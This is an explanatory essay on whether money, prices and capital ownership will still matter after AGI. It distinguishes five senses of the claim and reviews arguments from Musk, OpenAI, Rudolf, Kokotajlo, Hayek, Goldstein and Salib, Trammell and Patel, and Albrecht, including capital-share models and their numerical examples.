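# Will money and capital still matter after advanced AI?

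## What does it mean to say that money will not matter after AGI?

For several years, company heads, investors and researchers in the AI industry have predicted, in various wordings, that money won't matter after AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Some who make the prediction expect AGI to create such abundance that nobody will need to think about what anything costs. Others expect it to disrupt society so much that earlier savings will be worth little. Their opponents hold that ownership will matter more than ever, because people who can no longer earn a living by working will have little besides what they own to live on or bargain with. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "money won't matter" to make at least five different claims.

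### Terms

Labour is human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital means the things people have built that produce goods and services, such as factories, data centres, robots and software, and also shares in them. Money is whatever people generally accept in payment. Money can buy capital, but one can lose value while the other keeps it. A person with a million dollars in cash can spend it later at whatever prices then apply, while a person with a million dollars of shares in a power station has a claim on what the station earns. If a government prints too much currency, the cash loses much of its value, but the shares may keep theirs. Wealth is everything a person owns, including money, capital, land and other claims, minus debts.

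Elon Musk's fortune shows why the distinction between money and capital matters. *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he made this forecast days before the stock-market listing of his rocket company, SpaceX, made him the world's first trillionaire. When the interviewer, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, brought up the fortune, Musk answered that it was a percentage of companies he had built and was not sitting in a bank account. If owning companies still mattered, he could be right about money and lose almost nothing.

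A property right is a claim, enforced by some power, to use a thing, exclude others from it or sell it. Today courts and police enforce these claims. Whether anyone would enforce them after AGI, and for whom, depends on power as much as on economics.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation in nearly every field. Full automation means that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour. AGI alone might not bring this about, because someone or something would still have to do physical work such as laying bricks and lifting patients. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims people want it to. It matters for wealth because an AI that ignores human wishes may also ignore human property, and because an AI that obeys someone may enforce that person's idea of who owns what.

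### Why the question has become practical

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its public share offering. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors that Claude writes "a large and growing share" of its code, and that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries. The public will therefore be able to buy a small share of the capital that may replace labour. Whether to buy depends partly on what the shares would be worth if the company succeeded.

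### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who says that money will not matter may be making any of the following five claims. Each could conceivably be true while the other four are false.

(a) Prices and markets disappear, and something other than buying and selling decides who gets what. This could happen if a single AI planned the whole economy. Wealth might still matter even then. The planner could hand out goods in proportion to the shares people held on some recorded date, and weight their votes on the plan the same way. Today's large owners would then still live better than other people and have more say in decisions.

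(b) Ownership stops yielding income. Suppose that machines build more machines until competition among their owners drives returns so low that each machine earns back only what it cost. Nobody could then live on dividends. Owners could still sell their assets, as people can sell gold even though it pays no income, and spend the proceeds on a house or political influence.

(c) What people own before AGI does not carry over. A war, a confiscation or a new ruler who redistributes property could cause this. Afterwards, shops might still open, shares might still pay dividends and the rich might still run the country, but different people would be rich.

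(d) Owners keep their holdings after AGI, but extra wealth buys little more that they want. Wealth has diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit adds less to its owner's satisfaction than the one before. If a small income already paid for superb medicine, a fine house and a staff of robots, the thousandth million would add almost nothing for an owner with simple tastes, even though the fortune still paid dividends and the owner could still use it to sway an election. The claim fails for somebody who wants power or positional goods, which people value because others have less of them, such as the best beach on the coast.

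(e) Wealth no longer gives power over what happens. Markets and dividends survive, and the rich keep their old fortunes and can still enjoy them, like aristocrats who kept their estates after losing their seats in parliament. But no amount of money can change a law or redirect the machines, because voters, a ruler or the AI itself have blocked every way of using wealth to influence decisions.

Some of these outcomes would tend to occur together. A ruler strong enough to abolish markets could also seize property. But an argument for one claim is seldom an argument for another, and public discussion often confuses them. Musk's case is typical. In July 2026 he told the *Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036, because people want money for goods and services and machines will produce more of both than anyone can consume. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg,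 2026) also quotes an earlier interview in which Musk said that money "disappears as a concept". Such abundance would support the claim that extra wealth buys little its owner wants, but it gives no reason to think that prices will vanish. Musk himself predicted deflation, a general fall in prices, which requires prices to exist. The press has taken the idea further, with Royle (2025) telling readers of *Fortune* that if Musk is right, their salaries, savings and investments could all be irrelevant within a few decades. Those three could be affected very differently, since full automation would end most salaries and might make investments the only income left.

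The investor Vinod Khosla replied that he would modify Musk's forecast to say that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". His correction is sound, because an economy could produce enough for everyone without everyone getting a sufficient share. If the machines' owners kept the output, people without money would still be worse off for lacking it.

### OpenAI's warning to investors

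The best-known statement of the idea came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its website told prospective investors that they could lose everything they put in, that they would be wise to think of an investment as a kind of donation, and that they might find it hard to tell "what role money will play" once AGI exists. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported the notice while OpenAI was still an unusual hybrid, a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns and passed the surplus to the nonprofit. A year or so later, NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete* quoted the same words under a headline that made them sound more like a forecast, though OpenAI had said only that it did not know. The notice is compatible with all five claims without committing the company to any of them.

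It did not deter investors either. NDTV's article also mentioned a funding round, led by the Japanese firm SoftBank, that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Investors were evidently willing to bet that a stake in an AGI company would be worth having, or at least that they could resell it before finding out whether money would still matter.

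OpenAI has since made itself look more like an ordinary company. In May 2025 it announced that it would drop the limit on returns, which it said had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many strong AGI companies. It completed the change that October. OpenAI's *Our structure*, its web page on the new structure, has no warning about the role of money. It states that all holders now own the same "traditional stock", which rises in value with the company, and values the controlling foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. The missing warning is weak evidence of a change of mind, since a company that rewrites its structure also rewrites its notices. The reason OpenAI gave in May is more interesting, because if one organisation controlled AGI, its decisions could determine what everyone else's holdings were worth. Several rivals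 would have to trade with one another and with the rest of the world, so ordinary ownership would be more likely to matter.

### Rudolf and Kokotajlo

In December 2024 the blogger L Rudolf L published an essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Rudolf began by saying that the popular slogan that money will not matter after AGI is almost certainly wrong. The essay asked readers to suppose that AI does nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, leaving human work with almost no market value. A revised version appears in the series The Intelligence Curse.

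The argument starts from the observation that money has trouble buying talent today. Gifted people are rare, buyers who lack the gift can seldom recognise it, and many of the best care more about their own project than about a higher offer. Investors therefore pay enormous sums for a share in what a few founders might do. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could pay for the chips could run a copy of the star researcher and have it work on whatever they liked. Capital would then turn directly into results in any field, while people who live by their work would lose most of their bargaining power and the chance to rise from nothing by exceptional effort. Rudolf added that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. The essay's best default outcome is a richer, more unequal and very static version of Norway, where everyone lives well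 on the proceeds of AI, as Norwegians do on oil, but almost nobody can change their social position.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, replied that people like him use the slogan to mean that saving now to spend after AGI is a bad plan, because savings may not survive the transition and may add little to their owner's life if they do. They accept that the economy after AGI may well have money in it. Rudolf agreed with nearly all of this, said he had never intended the essay as advice about saving, and conceded that opening with the slogan had probably misled people. Kokotajlo concluded that the two had been talking past each other. Rudolf later added a note at the top of the essay, because many readers had taken "capital" to mean just money or had assumed that his main worry was inequality between individuals. The first mistake was easy to make, because the essay used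 "capital" for both capital goods and the money that can pay for them.

The two positions are compatible. If the owners of a few AI companies came to decide almost everything, capital would matter more than ever. In the same world, a schoolteacher with $200,000 in a pension fund could gain nothing from having saved, either because the fund had become worthless or because a public income already provided everything it could have bought.

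The exchange was partly a misunderstanding, but Rudolf and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what would happen. Rudolf concluded that whoever holds significant capital at the start will keep a permanent advantage, which requires that holdings carry over, at least for the largest owners. Kokotajlo doubted that they would. He thought it possible, for example, that favour with the leaders of an AGI project would matter more than any sum saved beforehand. Neither had evidence that could settle the question.

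### The "permanent underclass"

During 2025 and 2026, a cruder version of Rudolf's worry spread through Silicon Valley under the name "permanent underclass". The theory is that people have a few years left to build wealth before AI and robots replace human labour completely and everyone's economic position becomes fixed. Chayka, in the *New Yorker*, treated the phrase as an online joke with a sincere fear behind it. In the *New York Times* essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass*, Sun (2026) found the fear among engineers, founders and investors across the political spectrum, and described it as a fear that ordinary people will lose their economic leverage.

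According to *Op-Ed on AI Raises Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* (2026), Sun traces the word "underclass" to the 1960s, when it referred to workers whom automation had displaced. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* describes a harsher use, for poor people who lived on welfare although they were able to work. In the AI debate, the word no longer carries that reproach, because nobody in the imagined future could find work however hard they tried. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* extends the idea to countries, warning that those that build no advanced AI of their own could end up in the same position.

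People who rush to get rich before it is too late are assuming that markets will last, that ownership will pay and that their present holdings will carry over. Musk, by contrast, told a podcast audience in January 2026 not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Fortune, 2026). Both ideas circulate among the same people, but they lead to opposite decisions about saving for retirement.

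The blogger Scott Alexander mocked the panic in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which names Rudolf, under the surname Laine, among the writers whose articles inspired it. Alexander observed that the people who spread the phrase are already well-off and fear being only well-off. He thought that few possible futures fall between total annihilation and limitless plenty, with a few oligarchs capturing everything, and that his readers would be fine even in those. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst case is to own "a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". The arithmetic is fair, since a very small share of an enormous total can still be a great deal. But the argument relies on the rich remaining generous to strangers through an upheaval that might change their habits. It also answers a fear of poverty,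 whereas Rudolf and Sun were writing about leverage, and someone who is given a moon may have no say in anything beyond it.

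## Would an economy run by AI still use money and prices?

Prices could disappear only if something else served their functions, or if those functions were no longer needed. One function is rationing. When a good is scarce, people who value it at less than its price leave it for others. Prices also convey knowledge, which the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek considered their real function.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of tin. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The price rises, and thousands of people use less tin, switch to substitutes or look for new supplies. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they do not need to.

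Hayek joined a dispute about whether a government could plan an economy, which *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) traces to Ludwig von Mises. Mises argued that common ownership of factories would abolish the market prices people need to compare production plans. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Hayek objected that nobody could gather all the facts in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Official statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, who could learn from prices the few things they needed to know about the rest of the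 world.

Economists later proved a version of this. As *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) summarises the result, prices coordinate an economy using the fewest numbers of any method that reaches an efficient outcome and lets people keep their tastes and costs private. The proof assumes that deals have no side effects on outsiders and that there are no economies of scale. The second assumption fits AI badly, since a model costs a great deal to train but very little to copy.

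### The case for a planner

Hayek's argument depended on limits to what people can hold in their minds and put into words. AI may relax both limits. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a head office and its local managers, as in a chain of cafés. As long as only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes, it is better for the manager to own the café, because owners have more reason to learn about their customers. Once AI can record that knowledge and send it to head office, central ownership may be better.

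Joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by a factor λ, and the manager could get a fraction α of the ordinary return without head office. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. If head office can keep track of only K cafés out of N, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). For example, with 100 cafés whose managers could get a fifth of the return alone, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if head office can follow 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100.

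Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, which linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and soon let central managers decide what each shop would stock. But Walmart still buys from suppliers and sells to customers at prices, and its computers learn from what shoppers choose at those prices. It processes market information centrally but has not replaced the market. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, adds that AI can also spread knowledge, so that the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. He doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

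A commenter on Rudolf's essay asked why a strong superintelligence would coexist with an economy at all. The commenter argued that the first superintelligent agent would take control of everything within reach and have nobody to trade with. If several appeared at once, they would agree on a compromise between their goals and then act as one. On this view, a superintelligence would also have better ways than trade to learn what people want. Rudolf conceded that the case for money fails if a single AI runs a command economy, but thought it far from clear that the world would reach exactly that outcome. They disagree mainly about how many independent decision-makers there will be, which economic theory cannot settle.

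Even a single AI running the economy would need something like prices. Hayek pointed out that a single mind that knew all the facts would still have to give each scarce resource a number showing its value to the whole plan. Otherwise it would have to rework the whole plan whenever a little copper ran short. Economists call these numbers shadow prices. Nobody earns or spends them, so an AI could keep using them even if people's money no longer bought anything.

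### Goldstein and Salib's reply

*Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib, defends markets against this imagined planner. It first distinguishes processing information from getting it out of people. Goldstein and Salib accept that computers can take over much of the processing. But much of the information an economy needs is tacit, meaning that people cannot easily put it into words. A family may not know how much they value a bigger kitchen until they have to give up a holiday for it. On a stronger view, also from Hayek, there is no fact about how much they value it until they choose.

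*Crisis without Collapse* argues that abolishing prices would create a problem for AI planners. A planning model would learn from records of what people chose when they had to pay, and without prices it would lose that data. It could ask people what they wanted, but they could exaggerate without giving anything up. If it made them give something up for each request, it would be using a form of prices again.

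This is a good argument about consumers, but under full automation it covers less of the economy than Hayek's original did. There would be no human shippers or estate agents. Machines would hold the knowledge those people used to have, and a planner might be able to read it directly. The planner could then give everyone a budget of points to spend on goods at posted rates, and run the factories without a market or shareholders.

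Goldstein and Salib next rely on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. According to the first theorem, an ideal competitive market reaches such an outcome. If Ann would trade as many as two apples for a pear, and Bob would accept one apple for his pear, both can gain from a trade, and in an ideal market every such trade happens. So even a perfect planner could not make everyone better off than an ideal market does. According to the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way.

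They then consider the best case for the planner, in which innovation has run out, the planner knows all it needs to know, and its only goal is to maximise welfare. Even then, they argue, the planner could at best match the market, unless it was cheaper to run. They doubt it would be, because AI would also have made market transactions very cheap.

The theorems need strong assumptions. The first requires buyers and sellers to be too small to influence prices and to know what they are trading. There must be a market for everything people care about, including future deliveries and insurance, which rules out side effects such as pollution that nobody pays for. People must always want a little more of something. The second theorem also excludes economies of scale and requires lump-sum transfers, which are taxes and payments that people cannot alter by changing their behaviour.

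Some of these conditions might come closer to holding after AGI. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it cheaper to detect fraud and enforce contracts, so that a polluter and its neighbours could more easily strike a bargain. They are less convincing about monopoly. They observe that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate the world and that democracies can break up firms that grow too powerful, but this requires a government stronger than the firms. Economies of scale are another problem. To recover the cost of training, a developer has to charge more than one more copy of its model costs, so some people go without a copy that would have cost almost nothing to provide. A planner could give everyone a copy, so in this case it could beat the actual market.

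The main weakness of the reply is that if markets and planning work equally well, nobody has a reason to keep markets. A government or an AI with a working planner might prefer it because planning lets the planner decide who gets what. Efficiency would not protect ordinary people either. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, since the others could gain only at that person's expense. And a ruler who knew enough about everybody to make perfect lump-sum transfers might know enough to do without the market. Goldstein and Salib also say that people choosing policies now cannot count on a perfect AI overlord. That is sensible advice, but we cannot infer from it what a superintelligence would choose.

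### What would stay scarce?

If everything were abundant, there would be nothing to ration, by planning or by price. Goldstein and Salib doubt that such a post-scarcity society will arrive. People's satisfaction may approach a limit without ever reaching it, so that they always have some reason to want a little more. The population may also grow along with output, so that the average person is not vastly richer than today.

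Their first point is correct, but it does not show that every good would keep a price. Restaurants give away tap water, even though its supply is finite, because charging for it would be more trouble than it is worth. Food, ordinary housing and most medicine could also become free if machines made them cheaply enough.

Energy, matter and land could not all become free, because every robot and data centre uses them, and building more machines increases the demand. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5%. The essay presumes that this share will rise to 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though it may stay low for a long time. Some land would be far more expensive than other land. The price of the median American house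 buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but the very rich could bid the world's most beautiful beach up to almost any price, because technology cannot increase the supply of things valued for being the best of their kind. Great abundance would therefore most likely lead to an economy in which goods such as meals are free but the most desirable beaches are very expensive.

Scarcity does not guarantee trade, however. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise the case of two AIs that each want as much matter as possible, value every tonne equally and do not mind waiting. Neither can gain by swapping tonnes unless the other loses. Goldstein and Salib answer that the two could still specialise, with one working on rockets and the other on computers, and exchange the results. Even patient AIs would benefit, because the expansion of the universe puts more matter permanently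 out of reach every year.

### State ownership with markets

An economy without private capital need not be a planned one. Trammell describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital, but AI entrepreneurs manage it in competition with one another. Each entrepreneur tries out products and tracks only the prices and local facts that concern its own venture. Citizens receive cash from time to time and spend it as they like, but they make no decisions about production.

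Mises would have objected that prices for factories mean little unless the traders risk their own wealth. This objection is weaker for AI managers, because a state might be able to build them to pursue profit as keenly as any owner. The state would still have to let failing ventures close. It would also have to stop firms run by copies of the same model from colluding, which might be harder.

Private ownership could also survive with hardly any markets. One private company could own everything and plan it all from head office, as Walmart plans its shelves. Its shareholders would be immensely rich, whereas under Trammell's arrangement they would have lost everything even though markets were widespread. For people worried about their investments, who will own the machines therefore matters more than whether prices will survive.

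### Cash, bonds, shares and land

Even if markets and private ownership survive, some kinds of wealth could hold their value much better than others. Cash and ordinary bonds are nominal claims, meaning they promise a fixed number of dollars. A bond that promises $1,000 in 2046 will pay $1,000 however much prices have changed by then. Its value depends on the borrower's ability to pay, the central bank that manages the currency and the state behind it. Shares and land are real claims, whose value tends to rise with prices, but shares can become worthless if the company fails, and owners can lose their land if somebody seizes it.

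Whether AI will make prices fall, as Musk expects, depends on monetary policy as well as technology. If output grows by 10% a year and the central bank keeps total spending in dollars constant, prices fall by about 9% a year, which benefits people holding cash. If the central bank instead aims for 2% inflation, as many do now, cash loses value every year despite the same growth in output.

The economist Basil Halperin argued for something close to the first policy in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If one of a town's 100 firms becomes more productive and cuts its price, the other 99 would have to raise theirs to keep the average price level stable. Changing prices costs money, so letting the average fall is less wasteful. Halperin also announced a paper called "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity".

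Prices may rise before they fall. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a central bank that tries to keep everyone employed while firms automate. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so real wages have to fall. Employers rarely cut wages in dollars, so prices rise instead. Later, demand may be too weak because income shifts from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to capitalists, who save more. The interest rate needed for full employment may then drop below zero, a level the central bank cannot easily set. *AI Paradox* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, also predicts that AI will hold inflation down in the long run, but its predictions for the transition are much less certain.

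These studies concern economies in which people still work. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) also considered what happens after AGI. The natural interest rate, which keeps the economy in balance, would then be A − δ, where A is what a unit of machines produces in a year and δ is the part that wears out. If $100 of machines produced $40 a year and $10 of them wore out, the rate would be 30%. Machine-made goods would keep getting cheaper, while things that need human involvement would be the bottleneck.

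High interest rates would hurt anyone who already held long-term bonds. If the rate on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rose from 3% to 10%, the bond would lose about 86% of its market value. But economists disagree about whether rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. In that model, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%, so bondholders would keep their money but could expect to end up much less wealthy than shareholders.

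### How AIs might pay one another

AIs that trade would want a common unit of account even if they could barter instantly. A thousand goods have 499,500 exchange ratios between them, but only 999 prices if one of the goods is the unit. But they wouldn't have to pay in that unit. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin described the economist Fischer Black's old idea of an economy without nominal prices. Shoppers would pay for groceries with whatever assets they owned, such as shares in an index fund, and the shop would instantly exchange them for something it preferred. People find this impractical because they dislike recalculating and assets take time to sell, but AIs would have less trouble with either.

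Nobody knows whether AIs would use fund shares, claims on computing time or ordinary dollars as money. The American government collects taxes in dollars, so AI firms that owed those taxes would need dollars even if something else were more convenient. So would firms with dollar debts, or with human customers and suppliers who insisted on dollars. If those obligations disappeared, AIs could abandon the dollar and keep trading with one another. Anyone who had kept their savings in cash would then have very little left, even though money and markets had survived.

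## Would owning machines still pay once machines can do all the work?

Holding shares in robot factories instead of cash would protect a saver from the end of the dollar only if the factories earned something. They might earn back only what they cost, or their owners could receive nearly all the income in the economy. The outcome depends mainly on how well machines can replace people and whether anything else machines need becomes scarce.

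### How income divides between owners and workers

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)(AL)^r]^(1/r)

Y is total output, K is the stock of capital and L is the amount of labour. A measures how productive each worker is, so AL is labour adjusted for skill and technology. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production. The exponent r (not an interest rate) determines how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines, firms use about s% more machines per worker. Capital and labour are substitutes when s is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

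The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital instead of to workers. In a competitive market a machine earns its marginal product, which is the extra output that one more machine makes possible. In this formula the marginal product is a(Y/K)^(1 − r). Multiplying it by K gives the owners' total income, and dividing that by Y gives their share:

capital share = aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)(AL)^r]

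If a is 0.35 and K and AL both start at 1, output starts at 1 and owners receive 35% of it. Now suppose capital grows a hundredfold while AL stays the same.

| | Capital share | Total output | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| K = 100, s = 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.53 | 0.01 | 1.52 |
| K = 100, s = 1 | 35% | 5.01 | 1.75 | 3.26 |
| K = 100, s = 2 | 84% | 17.22 | 14.53 | 2.70 |

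If the number of machines grows a hundredfold and s is 0.5, their owners together earn about a fortieth of what they used to, because there are too few people to use the machines. Trammell and Patel give the example of a third hammer, which adds little for somebody with two hands. With the same increase and an s of 2, the machines stay useful without more people, and owners earn about forty times as much as before.

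Workers earn more in all three cases. When s is 2, their share of income falls from 65% to 16%, but total income grows so much that wages still quadruple.

### Piketty and the evidence from the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute wealth or something like a major war destroys it. The rich save more of their income than other people and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster. But this growth raises capital's share of income only if s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. If s is below 1, returns fall faster than capital grows, and workers receive most of the benefit. Piketty believed that capital had been a good substitute for labour for hundreds of years.

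Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about this, and the evidence they collect is strong. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among the most advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares, as one would expect if capital and labour were complements. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck in production. And if adding machines had been useful without adding workers, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

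Piketty's own evidence came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France. Both countries had less capital relative to output than before or now, yet capital's share of income dipped instead of rising. The economist Matthew Rognlie argued that the pattern reverses if one excludes housing and properly accounts for depreciation and the changing prices of capital goods.

Recent changes are harder to judge. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically varied between 20% and 40%. In American business outside farming it has lately reached 44%, although the share for the whole economy is lower and has risen less. In a discussion with Trammell on Patel's podcast in June 2026, Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, said that the apparent fall in labour's share might come from changes in accounting. He mentioned a paper that finds no fall when the accounting stays the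 same.

Trammell added that no product is yet fully automated across its whole supply chain. A chip factory may have few workers, but people design its equipment, mine its materials and build its power supply. With the whole chain included, capital receives about 50% of what Americans spend on computers and electronics, a share that has been very stable. If capital's share approached 100% for some product, that would be clearer evidence of a new kind of economy than a change of a few percentage points in the national capital share.

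### What full automation would change

The historical estimates concern machines that needed people to build, run or repair them, so they are a poor guide to machines that do not. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how machines could go from complementing workers to substituting for them. In their model, production requires many small tasks, all of them necessary. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

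Suppose there are enough machines to do as much work as the whole human workforce. As long as machines can handle fewer than half of the tasks, people are scarce in the remaining tasks and earn more than machines do. Once machines can handle more than half, there are more people than the remaining tasks require, so some have to compete with machines, and the general wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. If there were enough machines to do nine times as much work as the workforce, wages would not fall to that level until machines could handle nine-tenths of the tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether automation, which makes labour less scarce, outpaces the building of more machines, which makes it scarcer.

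Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for automation. If some tasks always remain too complex to automate, and automation continues at its usual pace, wages can rise forever. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, growth becomes about ten times faster but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation pushes wages down until enough new machines have accumulated to make labour scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary of this work, reports that growth settles at 18% a year in one AGI scenario while labour's share falls dramatically.

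If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, s is infinite and the formula reduces to Y = aK + (1 − a)AL. Each extra machine then adds 0.35 to output, no matter how many there already are. With a hundred times as much capital, owners would receive 98% of income. Full automation need not make s infinite, because people might still prefer some human-made goods. But if s is above 1 and capital keeps growing relative to labour, capital's share of income still approaches 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore expect Piketty to be right about the future, because owners' savings would compound without a scarcity of workers bringing returns down.

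In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from their premises. He adds that some of the premises are unstated, including that people will still own most of the capital and that somebody will respect their claims to it.

### When would owners stop building machines?

Capital's share of income can rise without ever approaching 100%, as the economist Brian Albrecht pointed out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). People build machines only if the return covers depreciation, which is the value the machines lose each year, plus whatever savers demand for waiting to spend their money. For capital to outgrow labour without limit, the return has to stay above this minimum however much capital already exists.

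In the example with s at 2, the marginal product of capital is a² + a(1 − a)/√K. It starts at 35%, falls to 14.5% when capital has grown a hundredfold, and then approaches a², or about 12%. Albrecht suggests that savers might demand 3% a year, and that the most advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete. The hurdle would then be 33%. In the example, people would stop adding machines after capital had grown by only 20%, when owners were receiving 37% of income. If depreciation were 15%, capital would grow almost sixteenfold and the share would reach 68%. If it were 5%, the hurdle would be 8%, the return would never fall that low, and the share would approach 100%. (These figures assume that capital starts out equal to one year's output, so they illustrate the condition and do not predict anything.)

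Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel concluded too quickly that easy substitution implies a share of 100%. But obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than his figures suggest. A chip becomes obsolete because next year's chip does more for the same price. If chips improved by 25% a year, a dollar would buy about nine times as much capacity after a decade, and in the example the lowest possible return on that dollar would rise from 12% to over 100%. If chips stopped improving, they would stop becoming obsolete, leaving only physical wear, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 5%. Either way, the return would eventually exceed the hurdle, as long as s stayed above 1 and nothing else ran short.

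A stronger point in Albrecht's essay is that the return depends on what buyers will pay. The trillionth chip might work as well as the first and still be worth much less. Trammell told Patel that one could describe Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, as a law that the value of a computation halves every 18 months. This pattern may be changing. Patel replied that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though chips were now better and far more plentiful, because smarter AI models had given it more valuable uses.

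Albrecht's condition also makes it unlikely that ownership will stop paying. Savers who demand 3% will stop building machines when the return after depreciation falls to 3%, so existing owners will continue to earn about that much. The return could fall to zero only if somebody kept building anyway. A government might do so for military reasons, or a billionaire might do so because he wanted the world's largest fortune and did not care about the income. Their building would lower the return for small investors too.

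### Land and other bottlenecks

Machines also need energy, materials and land. People can make more of most of the things that are scarce today. Fortune (2026) lists grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and gallium (about 99% of which is refined in China), and argues that the lasting profits often go to the owners of scarce inputs rather than to AI companies. But high prices encourage competitors to build more turbines and refineries, so those profits may not last. Korinek and Suh expect the same of chips, which could earn very high returns for a long time before becoming just another kind of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that when human thinking is no longer essential, physical capital will become the main limit on growth. That would favour the owners of robots and power stations over the owners of AI models.

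Land is different because little more of it can be made, however high its price. Suppose that full automation has removed labour from the formula and that land takes its place. Landowners start with 5% of income, roughly today's natural-resource share, and s between machines and land is 0.5. By the time capital has grown fiftyfold, landowners receive 72% of income and the return on machines has fallen from 95% to 8%. Savers who require a 3% return after 5% depreciation then stop adding machines. The outcome for machine owners is the same as in the first example, except that the income goes to landowners instead of workers.

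Nobody knows whether s between machines and land will be that low. The natural-resource share was much higher in the distant past and, according to Trammell and Patel, shows few signs of rising again. Farmers found ways to grow more food on less land, and AI might find many more such substitutes. The 5% also leaves out urban land, most of which is valuable because it is near other people. If machines did all the work, a plot in central London might lose some of its value while land in a sunny desert gained value. So an investor who correctly predicts that workers will lose their share of income could still buy the wrong asset.

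### Would wages fall?

Wages need not fall when labour's share of income does, as the first example showed. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that for any ratio of capital to labour there is a labour share at which wages are highest. If the actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages while reducing labour's share. They estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and the eleven other industrialised countries they studied, and that its fall accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. These results concern economies in which people still do much of the work, and they may not hold when machines can do all of it.

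*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which labour and AI together perform tasks, and production combines those tasks with ordinary physical capital. In this model, more AI reduces labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1. It reduces wages only if that elasticity is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is 0.35, the second threshold is about 2.9, so at an elasticity between 1 and 2.9, more AI raises wages while reducing labour's share.

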